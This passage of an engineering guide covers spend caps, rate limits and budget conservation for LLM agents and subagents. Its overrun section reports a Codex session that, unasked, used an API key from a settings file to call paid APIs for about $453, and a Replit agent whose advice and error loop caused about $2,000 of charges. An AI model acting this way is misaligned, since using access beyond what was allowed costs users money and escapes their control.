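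Anthropic documents a way to change a workflow's concurrency limit but not its limit of 1,000 agents in total. The script can keep the large run to 500 agents by counting each one it launches, stopping at 500 and returning a list of the files it didn't reach. Before the run, the operator should read the script to check that it counts every launch, including any inside a loop that repeats until it finds nothing new.

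## Setting spend caps and rate limits on model calls

A cap on agents and turns doesn't limit how much text each call processes, so an operator also needs limits on the calls themselves. The operator can set these on a single request, on a session, at a gateway between the agents and the provider, or on the team's account with the provider. A request or session limit can match the budget for one task. Gateway and account limits cover everything the team runs, including a new session that a script starts after an earlier one reached its cap.

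### Advice, warnings and stops

Some settings that look like limits are only guidance for the model or information for a person. Claude Code's workflow size guideline, for example, gives the model a target of fewer than 5, 10 or 50 agents, and the default is fewer than 10 on most plans. Anthropic doesn't enforce the target, so a prompt that calls for a bigger run overrides it.

Claude Code also shows a "Large workflow" warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected use passes 1.5 million tokens. The run continues unless somebody stops it, and the warning doesn't appear when ultracode is on. The example agent reads almost 3 million tokens, so if the projection includes cached tokens, a workflow with one such agent would trigger the warning. People who see a warning on every run will probably stop reading it.

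A spend cap stops the work, unlike the guideline and the warning. An unattended run needs at least one hard limit like this because nobody is there to act on a warning.

### Limits on a single request

A developer who calls Claude directly sets max_tokens, the most output tokens one request may produce. When a reply reaches that length, the provider cuts it off. The setting doesn't limit the input or the number of requests.

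Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget that the developer passes in the request to cover a whole agent loop. Anthropic's servers add a running countdown to the conversation so that the model can pace itself and finish with a summary. The model may exceed the budget if interrupting its current action would be worse than completing it.

A task budget counts each token once, even though the harness resends the history on every call. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens makes three requests that use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, which leaves 81,000. By this count, the 50-turn example agent uses about 100,000 tokens, although it reads 2.95 million in total. Using the larger figure as the task budget would set it about 30 times too high.

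The budget also resets with each new user message that carries no tool results, even one that only says "Continue." A harness that sent this message whenever the agent stopped would keep resetting the budget.

Task budgets don't cover subagents, because each budget applies to a single conversation. A subagent's report counts towards its parent's budget, but the work that produced it doesn't. Developers who build their own harness would have to give each subagent its own budget. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets.

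### Limits on a session

Anthropic's developer kit lets users set a maximum budget in dollars that covers subagents. Anthropic says that when spending reaches the cap, new subagents fail to launch and Claude Code stops any running background subagents. This requires version 2.1.217 or later. Claude Code has a similar flag, --max-budget-usd, but according to documentation that LinuxJedi quotes in a blog post, it works only in print mode, the non-interactive mode people use in scripts.

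Claude Code checks the cap against a cost estimate from a price table built into the software, so an old installation can undercount after a price rise. The response that crosses the cap also adds to the bill. The budget starts over when an application clears the conversation or resumes an old session with a new call. A script with a $15 cap that resumed a failing session ten times could therefore spend $150 on the resumed calls alone.

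OpenAI's Agents API records token use for the main agent and its subagents, according to *Observability and usage*, but recording use doesn't limit it. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives developers code for a spending cap that sets money aside before each call. The code doesn't cover agent runs that OpenAI's servers manage, so it can't cap spending by the subagents those servers launch.

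### Limits at a gateway

A gateway is a server that forwards model calls to a provider and can refuse them. It helps when several people's agents share one provider credential, because the provider's bill then can't show who spent the money. Anthropic offers a gateway that can cap spending for each developer, each group or the whole organization. Its stated reason is the risk that a runaway group of agents will spend everyone's money. On every request, the gateway checks the developer's spending so far against their caps and refuses the call if they are over any cap.

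Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a similar control for calls to different models and providers. An operator can set a dollar budget for a user, a team or an application over a fixed or rolling period. When spending reaches the budget, Cloudflare blocks further requests until the period resets. The budget applies only to models whose prices Cloudflare knows, so spending on a new or private model may not count towards it.

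A provider's cap covers only its own service. As the software company Torii points out, Google can cap a Gemini project but can't see what the same team spends on Claude. A gateway can cover both if the agents have no credentials except those for the gateway.

Anthropic says a group cap in its Enterprise plan applies to each member separately, so a $200 cap on a group of ten people allows $2,000 in total.

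### Limits on the provider's account

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes between a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes requests fail. A monthly limit becomes a hard limit only if the account's owner also turns on "Enforce a hard limit".

OpenAI applies hard limits to a project or to the whole organization. Reaching an organization limit stops every project, so runaway agents could use it up and interrupt a live product that shares the account. If the agents run in their own project, a project limit interrupts only them.

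Spending limits on existing OpenAI accounts need to be checked again because, according to Torii, OpenAI removed hard limits earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July. While the limits were gone, a user in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* could still see an old limit on a progress bar and asked whether it had any effect.

Anthropic caps each account's monthly spending by default. Its *Rate limits* lists caps of $500 for the Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. An organization can set a lower limit for itself and for each workspace, which is Anthropic's equivalent of a project. But it can't set a spend limit on the default workspace, so agents should use a key from another workspace.

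A monthly cap can also lock a team out for weeks. If agents reach the tier's cap on the second of the month, Anthropic pauses the account until the first of the next month unless the organization gets a higher limit. A daily cap at a gateway would interrupt work for hours instead.

### Requests and tokens per minute

Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. On the Start tier, the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. Cache reads don't count towards the input limit.

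OpenAI counts cached input toward its rate limits, according to its guide to prompt caching. Groq, which hosts open models, subtracts cached input only after processing the request. Parallel calls can therefore hit Groq's limit even if most of their input comes from the cache.

Under Anthropic's rules, 2 million input tokens a minute is enough for about 460 of the example agents instead of 17, so the agents reach the output limit first. Each agent writes 1,000 tokens a minute, and that limit allows 400 to run at once. They would cost about $1,540 an hour and reach the Start tier's $500 monthly cap in roughly 20 minutes. Anthropic's rate limits therefore do little to protect a small budget unless the team lowers them for its workspace.

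The request limit matters more when cache reads don't count toward the input token limit. A call that reads a million cached tokens costs about 20 cents on Opus 5.5 but uses almost none of the input token limit, so only the request limit restricts how many such calls an agent can make in a minute.

On OpenAI's service, a high output cap can also use up the rate limit, because OpenAI counts each request as its estimated size or its max_tokens, whichever is larger. At two requests a minute with max_tokens set to 128,000, each example agent would use 256,000 tokens a minute of the limit, so a limit of 2 million would support only seven agents. Anthropic doesn't count max_tokens this way.

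When an agent suddenly spawns many subagents, model calls can fail even below the rate limit. Once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI recommends increasing it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an orchestrator would need up to half an hour to double its traffic.

### What should happen at the limit

It is usually better to refuse new agents first, let the running ones finish and save their results, and use a hard stop only if they continue too long, because a hard stop wastes unfinished work. The harness needs to reserve enough money for the running agents to finish. The sixteen agents in the example can spend at most about $26 more if all have just started, so a run with a $100 cap should launch no more agents after it has spent $74. This limit holds only if each agent has a turn limit.

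Some products don't leave this margin. Netlify's *Limit AI feature usage* (2026) says that when a team reaches its credit cap, active agent runs stop and new ones can't start. Claude Code's maximum budget treats background subagents the same way. A hard stop is a sensible fallback, but the harness should try to wind the run down before it reaches the limit.

Claude Code can also pause a workflow when it reaches the usage limit on a Claude subscription. The agents that hit the limit wait, no new ones start, and the run resumes automatically shortly after the reset. Claude Code does this at most twice per run, and only if the limit resets within 24 hours, which a weekly limit may not. Otherwise, the affected agent fails.

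Agents that reach a limit can pause only in an interactive session signed in to a subscription, with automatic continuation turned on. They fail immediately in print mode, the developer kit and background sessions, where runs are most likely to reach a limit while nobody is watching.

A failed agent can make a workflow expensive to restart. When somebody relaunches a workflow, Claude Code reuses the results of completed agents until it reaches one that failed. It then reruns that agent and every agent that started after it, including those that had finished. If the 50th of 400 file auditors failed and the rest succeeded, a relaunch would rerun 351 auditors and cost about $565, assuming each cost as much as the example agent.

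Stopping the whole run before an agent fails avoids most of this cost. Claude Code doesn't count agents in a stopped run as failed, so at the default concurrency a relaunch reruns at most 16 unfinished auditors, which costs about $26.

Partial results also need to be labeled as incomplete. When an agent in a parallel workflow fails, its result becomes an empty value and the script continues. Anthropic's sample audit script drops empty values, so its final list could look complete while missing every file whose auditor failed. Claude Code's built-in research workflow handles this better because its report lists a claim as unverified if a rate limit prevents the agents from checking it.

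### When retries waste the budget

Retrying helps with a temporary rate limit but not with a spend cap. The two can look alike, because most of these controls return error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. A harness has to read the rest of the reply before it decides what to do:

| Cause | Reply | Useful response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A per-minute rate limit | 429, often with a waiting time | Wait at least that long, plus a short random delay |
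| OpenAI hard limit | 429 with a code that names the organization or project limit | Stop the run |
| Anthropic tier cap | 429 with a spend-limit code and no waiting time | Stop the run |
| Anthropic limit the customer set | 400 with the date when access resumes | Stop the run |
| Anthropic's gateway cap | 429 with an instruction not to retry and the time until the reset | Save the work and resume after the reset |

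The limit on the Claude Code workspace is an exception. Anthropic checks it separately and can return a 429 error with a waiting time, which a harness could mistake for a brief rate limit.

Retries multiply when two layers of software both make them. If a provider's software library tries each call three times and the application calls the library six times, one call can lead to 18 requests, and twenty agents could send 360 at once. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so retries can keep the agents blocked. It recommends turning off retries in one layer or counting attempts across both.

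A timeout is harder to handle because the provider may continue working after the client stops waiting. If it does, a client that retries pays twice for the same work. OpenAI's sample controller keeps the first call's money reserved and stops the run. That is stricter than most teams need for a three-cent call, but it keeps an unknown charge from being left out of the total.

### Overshoot with 20 calls in flight

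A cap that checks recorded spending can admit several calls before it counts any of them. Suppose a session has a $100 cap and $99.90 of recorded spending when 20 agents each send a call. All 20 see 10 cents remaining, so the harness sends them all. The final bill depends on what each call contains:

| Each of the 20 calls | Cost per call | Cost of 20 calls | Final spending |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
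| The example agent's average call | $0.032 | $0.64 | $100.54 |
| 108,000 tokens with an expired cache, 10,000 output tokens | $0.74 | $14.80 | $114.70 |
| A full million-token window with no cache, including 128,000 output tokens | $6.92 | $138.40 | $238.30 |

The ordinary case is harmless. The last row is unlikely, but a run could come close to it if, for example, 20 agents all opened the same huge log file. Capping the output at 8,000 tokens would still leave an overshoot of about $100, because most of the cost comes from the input. Lowering the limit on context length or concurrency would help more.

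Delayed metering adds to the overshoot. Twenty example agents together spend about $77 an hour, so if the recorded total runs five minutes behind, they can spend another $6.40 before the cap takes effect. OpenAI warns that it doesn't enforce its hard limits instantly and that spending can slightly exceed them, but gives no maximum delay. In *How monthly usage limit works*, a forum thread about an older version of the control, a user reported almost $90 of usage on a $20 limit.

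An operator can lower the cap below the true maximum by the amount spending is expected to overshoot. Alternatively, the harness can reserve the highest possible cost of each call before sending the call.

### A configuration for one team

Consider five developers who use Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Each does four ordinary runs a month at $64, for a total of $1,280, and a small unattended run every night costs $7, or $210 a month. They need Anthropic's Scale tier, because the Build tier stops at $1,000. The Scale tier's own cap is $200,000, so they have to set their own limits:

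| Where | Limit | At the limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Each request | 16,000 output tokens | The provider cuts the reply off |
| Nightly run | $15 | New subagents fail and background ones stop |
| Each developer, at the gateway | $130 a day | The gateway refuses calls until the next day |
| Workspace for nightly runs | $300 a month | The nightly runs fail until the next month |
| Workspace for developers | $1,700 a month | The developers' agents fail until the next month |
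| Whole organization | $2,500 a month | Every call fails, including those from other software |

The daily cap allows each developer two ordinary runs. If something went wrong for all five developers at once, they could spend $650 a day and reach the workspace limit on the third day. The organization limit leaves $500 for other software, so the agents can't use up the whole budget even if both of their workspaces reach their limits.

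The nightly workspace also needs low rate limits, because nobody is watching the runs. Limits of 20 requests, 50,000 uncached input tokens and 20,000 output tokens a minute leave room for an orchestrator and three subagents. At the example agent's average context, they limit spending to about $53 an hour. If a run's own cap failed, the run would take more than five hours to spend the workspace's monthly limit of $300. If every run reached its $15 cap, the monthly limit would stop them after 20 nights.

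On OpenAI's service, the team would use projects instead of workspaces, with hard limits turned on and an alert at half of each limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to keep project rate limits and alerts in a configuration file, which makes changes easier to review. The nightly token limit would need to be about 500,000 tokens a minute instead of 50,000, because OpenAI counts cached input and four agents near their 25th turn read about 456,000 tokens a minute.

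## Dividing one budget among a parent agent and its subagents

A token cap on each agent doesn't limit the total for a run if agents can launch more agents. Suppose every agent may use 3 million tokens, slightly more than the example agent needs for 50 turns. An agent that has used 2.9 million can launch a subagent, which starts with another 3 million. If agents launch five subagents each, down to three layers below the first agent, the resulting 156 agents can use 468 million tokens without any exceeding its cap.

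A cap on the whole run limits the total, but one agent can use up the tokens the others need. To limit both the total and each agent's use, the harness can take every subagent's tokens out of its parent's budget, so that launching an agent never increases the total budget.

### The conservation rule

Suppose an agent has a budget of B tokens, uses c of them itself and grants its k children B₁ to Bₖ. Budget conservation requires that:

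c + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ ≤ B

Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove that if every agent obeys this rule, the whole tree stays within the root's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no children and works upward:

1. An agent without children uses at most its own budget, because the harness stops it there.
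2. Take a parent whose children each stay within their budgets, counting everything below them. The parent and all its descendants together use at most c + B₁ + … + Bₖ, which the rule keeps at or below B.
3. Repeating step 2 for each layer extends the result upward until it covers the root.

A parent's own token use has to count against the same budget as its grants to subagents. If only the grants counted, a root agent with 10 million tokens could use all 10 million itself and grant another 10 million. Each layer could do the same, so a tree with three layers of subagents could use 40 million.

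A parent agent can easily grant its subagents the whole budget and leave nothing for itself. Talluri and colleagues apply the rule separately to iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. In their own illustration, an orchestrator with 30 iterations and 100 tool calls grants its three subagents a combined 30 iterations and 100 tool calls, so under the full rule it couldn't take any turns itself.

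The proof assumes that every run ends, that an agent chooses from finitely many actions at each step, and that every tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. The amount a model call uses depends on the length of the reply, which nobody knows in advance. When amounts vary, the guarantee covers only the expected total.

The proof also requires the harness to stop each agent before it exceeds its budget. The published algorithm checks the budget before each turn and records the tokens used afterwards, so an agent with one token left could pass the check and then make a call that reads 100,000 tokens. To prevent this, the harness needs an upper bound on the tokens the next call could use.

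If a script fixes the agents and their grants in advance, the harness can check the whole tree against the budget before making any model calls. If an orchestrator decides which agents to launch as it works, the harness has to check each launch. In both cases, a retry has to draw on the same budget as the attempt it replaces.

### A run with 10 million tokens

Suppose a root agent has 10 million tokens. It keeps 2.5 million for planning, reading the results and helping any child that runs short. It grants 1.5 million to each of five children, A to E. Each grant is enough for 34 of the example agent's turns, according to the context-growth formula.

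Child C splits its task, keeping 500,000 tokens and granting 500,000 to each of two subagents. Each subagent can take 18 turns. The root doesn't need to track these subagents, since the tokens they use come out of C's grant.

One of C's subagents uses all its tokens, the other uses 300,000, and C itself uses 400,000. C therefore returns 300,000. The other children return what they didn't use:

| Child | Granted | Used | Returned |
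| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| B | 1.5 million | 0.9 million | 0.6 million |
| C and its subagents | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| D | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| E | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 0 |
| Total | 7.5 million | 5.4 million | 2.1 million |

The root has used 800,000 of its own tokens by this point and has 3.8 million left, including those returned by its subagents. E ran out before finishing, so the root grants it another million. E uses 700,000 of that and returns the rest. The root then uses 600,000 on the final answer, and the run ends with 7.5 million tokens used and 2.5 million left.

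Once a child has finished, the rule counts the tokens it used instead of the tokens it was granted. This is safe only if the child and all its descendants have stopped. Otherwise, a subagent that is still running could use tokens that its parent has already returned.

### Fixed shares or a common pool

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes three ways for a parent agent to divide its budget among subagents. It can give them equal shares, shares proportional to the expected difficulty of their tasks, or the amounts they request, with a cap on each request. The paper suggests keeping 10–15% of the budget in reserve and returning unused tokens to a pool for agents that need more.

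Giving each agent an equal share is simple, but it is fair only when the tasks are similar. Shares based on task difficulty or on what each agent requests depend on estimates, and agents tend to underestimate their own token use.

Any fixed share can leave tokens idle. In the example, D held 900,000 tokens it didn't need while E ran out. The problem gets worse when nobody knows how many agents a run will launch. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the operator then has to set aside shares for the largest possible number of agents.

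In a common pool, all agents draw on the same balance, so no tokens go unused while an agent still has work to do. But one agent can use so many tokens that the others have too few to finish their work. Suppose five agents share 7.5 million tokens and take their turns at the same pace. Four are like the example agent and add 2,000 tokens a turn, while the fifth reads long documents and adds 20,000.

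The pool runs out during the 22nd turn. By then the agent reading documents has used at least 4.4 million tokens, and the others about 630,000 each. With fixed shares of 1.5 million tokens each, the document reader would have stopped after 12 turns, and the others could have taken 34 turns each.

A mixture usually makes more sense, in which each agent has a guaranteed share and can ask its parent for more from a reserve. The parent should check for progress before it agrees, because an agent that asks for more may be repeating work. Bai and colleagues found repeated work in many of the attempts that used the most tokens. If the parent approves every request, the reserve works like a common pool, and one agent can use it all. The parent also needs to keep enough tokens to read the results and write the answer.

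### Reserving tokens before a call and settling afterwards

Both shares and pools need an accurate balance while calls are in progress. Ye and Tan count tokens after each call, which can stop the next call but can't prevent one expensive call from exceeding the budget. A harness can prevent that by reserving tokens first:

1. It works out the most the call could use, which is the input plus the output limit.
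2. It moves that amount from the available balance to a reserved balance, or refuses the call if too little is available.
3. It sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it subtracts the actual use and returns the rest to the available balance. This step is settlement.

The harness has to check the balance and reserve the tokens as a single operation, so that two agents can't claim the same ones.

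In the earlier example, 20 agents each send a call when a session has 10 cents left. The example agent's average call costs about 3 cents, but a single call could cost 62 cents if the cache has expired and the reply reaches a limit of 16,000 tokens. A harness that reserves the maximum cost of each call would refuse all 20.

The drawback is that reservations tie up money. Twenty such calls would reserve $12.30 and spend only 64 cents. Settling each call returns the difference, but near the cap some agents would have to wait for other agents' calls to settle.

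Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared the amount a reservation system sets aside for each call with the call's actual cost. Using a simple estimate based on text length, plus a safety margin, the system reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and an average of 6.2 times across 5,190 calls. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens exactly brought reservations close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

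A reservation gives a firm limit only if the call can't exceed the reserved amount. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cap. Before relying on reservations, an operator should check whether the chosen model's output limit includes those tokens.

### How Agent Contracts performed

In Ye and Tan's framework, each agent has a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, tools, resources, time limit, success criteria and reasons to stop. An orchestrator writes a contract for each subagent, and the resources it grants them must fit within its own. Software outside the model tracks use after each action and halts any agent that exceeds a limit.

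The main test of sharing used three agents to research a topic, analyse the findings and write a report. It covered 50 topics, with a combined budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report no conservation violations, but that count covers the tokens the orchestrator granted, not the tokens the agents used. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The run could still have stayed within 100,000 if the other agents used less than their shares, but the grants alone couldn't guarantee that.

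In a coding test, one agent wrote a program and another reviewed it. Pairs with a contract solved 37 of 70 problems using an average of 3,461 tokens, while pairs without one solved 42 using an average of 34,606. The difference in success wasn't statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real drop in success.

The pairs with contracts were also limited to three rounds instead of six, and could see in their prompts how much budget remained. The test therefore doesn't show how much the 50,000-token budget contributed. The contracts made token use far more predictable, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens instead of 73,000. That would help an operator decide how large to make each share. Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash models, which are now old.

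### Budgets that a program can't copy

A programmer can break the conservation rule by accident. If the parent's budget is stored as an ordinary number, the code might pass the same 10 million tokens to each of five subagents. Khan wrote a Rust library that turns this kind of mistake into a compile error.

Rust gives many kinds of value a single owner. When a program hands such a value to another function, the compiler rejects any later use of the original name. Khan makes each budget this kind of value. To launch a subagent, the parent splits its budget and hands over one part. The code won't compile if the parent then tries to spend that part, copy it or give it to another subagent. A program can still discard a budget, but that only leaves tokens unused and can't breach the cap.

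Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns led to a test in which several subagents drew on one budget at the same time. An ordinary Python implementation exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Three more carefully written implementations, including a Python counter with a proper lock, never did. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked as well as the Rust library. Since a correct counter enforces the same cap, the library's advantage is that it protects against programming mistakes.

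The protection also works only within a single program. If one machine sends a budget to another as a number in a message, Rust does not prevent the receiver from using that number twice.

### When a timed-out subagent finishes late

Suppose child E runs on a different machine and stops responding. After 45 minutes the root assumes E has failed, takes back its 1.5 million tokens and grants them to a replacement. But only the connection had failed, so E keeps working. E and its replacement can now use 1.5 million tokens each, and a run with a budget of 10 million can reach 11.5 million. If the replacement also loses its connection, the root can repeat the mistake and add another 1.5 million.

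A longer timeout doesn't solve this. Zhu and Wang explain that however long the sender waits, it can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. A refund is safe only if the request never arrived.

A common pool has a similar problem when the connection between two machines breaks. If each machine keeps a copy of the last known balance, both can spend the same tokens. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this while letting both machines keep spending. A machine that has lost contact can't tell whether the other is spending too, so if each would approve a call when only it is asked, both will approve when both are asked. Either each token has to be assigned to one machine beforehand, or spending has to wait. Fixed shares are therefore more useful across several machines than on one.

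When branches rejoin, as when a reviewer reads reports from two subagents, the reviewer shouldn't receive the sum of the subagents' remaining balances, because both balances might include the same tokens. Zhu and Wang allow two budgets to merge only if they don't overlap, and the merge removes the tokens from both original owners in the same step.

### Keeping uncertain tokens charged

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to treat an uncertain call as spent until there is proof that it wasn't. Each machine keeps its budget in a database that survives crashes, and a trusted gateway sits between the agents and the service they pay for. A call then works as follows:

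1. The machine reserves the call's maximum charge and records it under a unique key.
2. It moves the reserved tokens into quarantine and signs a permit. Only then does it send the call.
3. The gateway checks the permit and accepts each key once. If the same call arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier outcome instead of repeating the work.
4. A signed receipt settles the actual charge and releases the rest. Proof that the gateway never accepted the call, and never will, releases everything.
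5. If neither arrives, the tokens stay in quarantine or an administrator writes them off.

At any moment, every token is either available, in transit between owners, reserved, quarantined, spent or written off. These six amounts add up to the original budget.

To replace E safely, the root first has the gateway refuse new calls from E. Calls the gateway has already accepted can still finish, and their tokens still count against the budget. Suppose E has used 600,000 tokens and has one call in progress that reserves 75,000. After that call settles, or an administrator writes it off, the root can grant at least 825,000 tokens to a replacement.

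The main drawback is that some of the budget can go unused. A machine out of contact has to stop when its share runs out, even if other machines have tokens to spare, and tokens can stay in quarantine permanently. The database writes also take time. Typical requests in the prototype took 10 to 12 milliseconds, much less than a model call that lasts several seconds, but Zhu and Wang don't present these timings as a measure of production speed.

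A program tested the design by checking every possible sequence of events in a small model with two units of budget and two machines. It covered 16,592 states and found no violations. In a version of the model that refunded tokens after a timeout, the program found a way to overspend within five steps.

A two-process prototype also went through ten failure scenarios, during which processes were killed nine times. A separate checker found no violations. The prototype didn't call a real model provider or transfer budget between machines, so the crash tests cover only part of the design. The guarantee fails if an agent can reach the service without going through the gateway, or if a call can use more budget than was reserved for it.

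A simpler design may be enough when the budget covers only tokens. If every model call passes through one gateway that also keeps the balance, a machine that can't reach the gateway can't call the model, so it can't spend from an outdated balance. The gateway can also refuse calls from a subagent that the root has replaced. The full protocol matters more when there are several gateways, or when the budget also covers payments and other actions that continue after a lost connection.

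### Limits that shrink along a chain

Some limits, such as delegation depth, don't have to be divided. If the root may have three layers of subagents below it, each child may have two, and a child that uses both doesn't reduce the depth available to the others. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings for a session, including delegation depth, compute cost and irreversible actions. Software outside the model tracks them, and a child's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's. The child also inherits a record of what the chain has already used instead of starting from zero.

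Muruaga proves that the amount of damage an agent could do never increases from parent to child. The proof follows a single chain of agents and doesn't add up the damage that one parent's children could do together. A parent with 10 million tokens left could give each of five children a ceiling of 10 million. Every ceiling would obey the rule, but together the children could use 50 million. The rule is enough to limit each chain, but to limit total token use, the software also needs to split the remaining tokens between the parent and its children or keep one shared count for all of them.

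Tests of the reference implementation covered 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight agents. The largest tests concerned prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads tricks it into harmful actions. These injection tests are better evidence about permissions than about token use.

### What operators can use now

All of these systems are research prototypes:

| Work | What exists | What the tests leave open |
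| :- | :- | :- |
| Ye and Tan | A reference implementation, mostly on Google's agent kit | Single calls that exceed an agent's budget |
| Talluri and colleagues | A research framework that its makers say is not a production product | Full runs on standard coding benchmarks |
| Khan | A Rust library, tried in one agent framework | Budgets that move between machines |
| Zhu and Wang | A two-process prototype | Real providers and transfers between machines |
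| Muruaga | A reference implementation in Python | Total token use by several children |

No widely used harness appears to implement budget conservation. In early 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight had iteration limits, timeouts and at least partial support for token limits, but none enforced conservation between a parent and its children. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw don't appear to enforce it either.

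The maximum budget in Anthropic's developer kit comes closest to dividing one budget, because the main agent and its subagents share a single dollar amount. However, a single subagent could use most of it. An operator can reduce that risk by also limiting each subagent's turns. For five subagents like the example agent, a limit of 34 turns each would keep each one within about 1.5 million tokens, although one that read long documents could still use far more.

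Developers who write their own harness can enforce the rule on one machine with a small amount of code. The harness stores each agent's budget and the number of tokens the agent has used, reserved and granted to its children. To launch a child, an agent must request a specific number of tokens, and the harness refuses the request if it would bring the sum of the agent's used, reserved and granted tokens above its budget. A single lock around these figures prevents two launches from claiming the same tokens.

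## Testing the limits and recognizing an overrun

A cap that looks correct in a configuration file can still fail in use. The harness may check it too late, a retry may bypass the counter, or the agents may spend money on something the cap doesn't cover. Past overruns suggest which failures to test for.

### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan searched for overruns in the public bug reports of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a report about runaway costs. Searches for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110 of them, dating from 2023 to April 2026.

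In 63 of the 110, a user reported an actual overrun. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that the software lacked a working budget control. Fourteen were requests for such a control, and five were borderline. Khan also sorted all 110 by what drove up the cost:

| Mechanism | Reports |
| :- | -: |
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Storage that multiplies cost | 13 |
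| No working budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to many subagents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are approximate. When a second person sorted the same reports, agreement on the mechanism was moderate (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many overruns had more than one cause. Agreement on whether a report was a bug or a feature request was much higher, at 0.84.

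Khan lists individual losses but doesn't give a typical figure. The largest, about $2,150, came from a single user and dominates the total, so most of the other documented losses were probably much smaller. Some reports measure tokens instead of money. In one, a single image encoded as text took up 254,201 input tokens, 31 times what the context window could hold.

The catalogue can't show how often agents overrun their budgets, because Khan chose projects partly for having such reports. The reports are also users' own accounts, and companies that lose money on private systems rarely file public bug reports. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without selecting for cost problems and found possible overruns or missing controls in 12. This suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but only one person coded the sample, often from just a report's title and first comment.

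### Three overruns from cause to stop

The best-documented case is described in a forum post, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), by a developer using the name dev112. The developer had split a batch of image and video analysis among ten Codex sessions on a ChatGPT subscription and told each to keep working until it finished its part. Without being asked, one session wrote Python scripts that called OpenAI's paid API directly, using a key from a settings file in the working folder. On 19 July the scripts sent 1,917 requests, used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. They also ran up charges on a Google key from the same file.

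None of the limits stopped the scripts. The subscription limit covered only Codex's own calls. The account had a $600 monthly limit, but July's bill came to $812. According to Torii, OpenAI didn't restore hard limits until 22 July, so the $600 setting was probably only an alert at the time. Three automatic card payments added another $329 of credit during the incident.

Codex's log didn't include the paid calls because the scripts that made them ran as separate programs. The developer found the charges on the billing dashboard, then disabled and replaced the keys and stopped the Codex processes. A working $50 limit on that key would have stopped the scripts after about 210 requests, at the day's average of 24 cents each.

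The session may have switched to the paid API before it reached its subscription limit, although the developer believes the limit caused the switch. According to the post's line references, the script's design appears at the start of the session's transcript and the limit message at the end. A session with no quota left would also have had trouble writing new scripts. If the switch came first, an instruction to stop at the subscription limit wouldn't have prevented it.

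In the second case, from Khan's catalogue, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a compaction loop, in which the context fills up again soon after the harness summarizes it. The harness then has to summarize it again, so the agent keeps using tokens without making progress. A fix arrived two days after the report. Another Claude Code report in the catalogue refers to at least ten more with the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025.

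Claude Code now stops one form of this loop. If a file or tool output refills the context several times in a row, Claude Code shows an error instead of retrying again. Anthropic suggests having the agent read the file in smaller pieces.

The third overrun cost about $2,000 in charges from an outside service. In *Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges*, a user of Replit, a platform for building apps, describes connecting a practice project to the service on the agent's advice. The agent then suggested switching from the service's test environment to its production environment, where calls cost money. It got stuck in a loop of errors and made a huge number of calls, most of which failed. A spend cap on model calls wouldn't have counted these charges. The user needed a limit on the outside account, or at least on how many times the agent could call the service.

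### Unbounded consumption on the OWASP list

An attacker can cause the same kinds of overrun on purpose. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, uses the term "unbounded consumption" for applications that don't properly control how much they consume. Examples include an attacker using a stolen key to run up a bill and a prompt that makes a reasoning model think far longer than it needs to. The risk ranked tenth on OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications and sixth on the 2026 list, according to SC Media, a security news site.

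OWASP also describes a session in which the cost of each turn climbs from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100 as the context grows. If the cost rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25. No single request looks unusual, so a limit on request size or rate wouldn't stop it. The same growth in cost could happen without an attacker.

The security company Forcepoint simulated another scenario from the list, in which a research agent looked up a topic and each result contained more "related" topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (a rule that stops the run when fan-out gets too high), it made one call and spent 2 cents.

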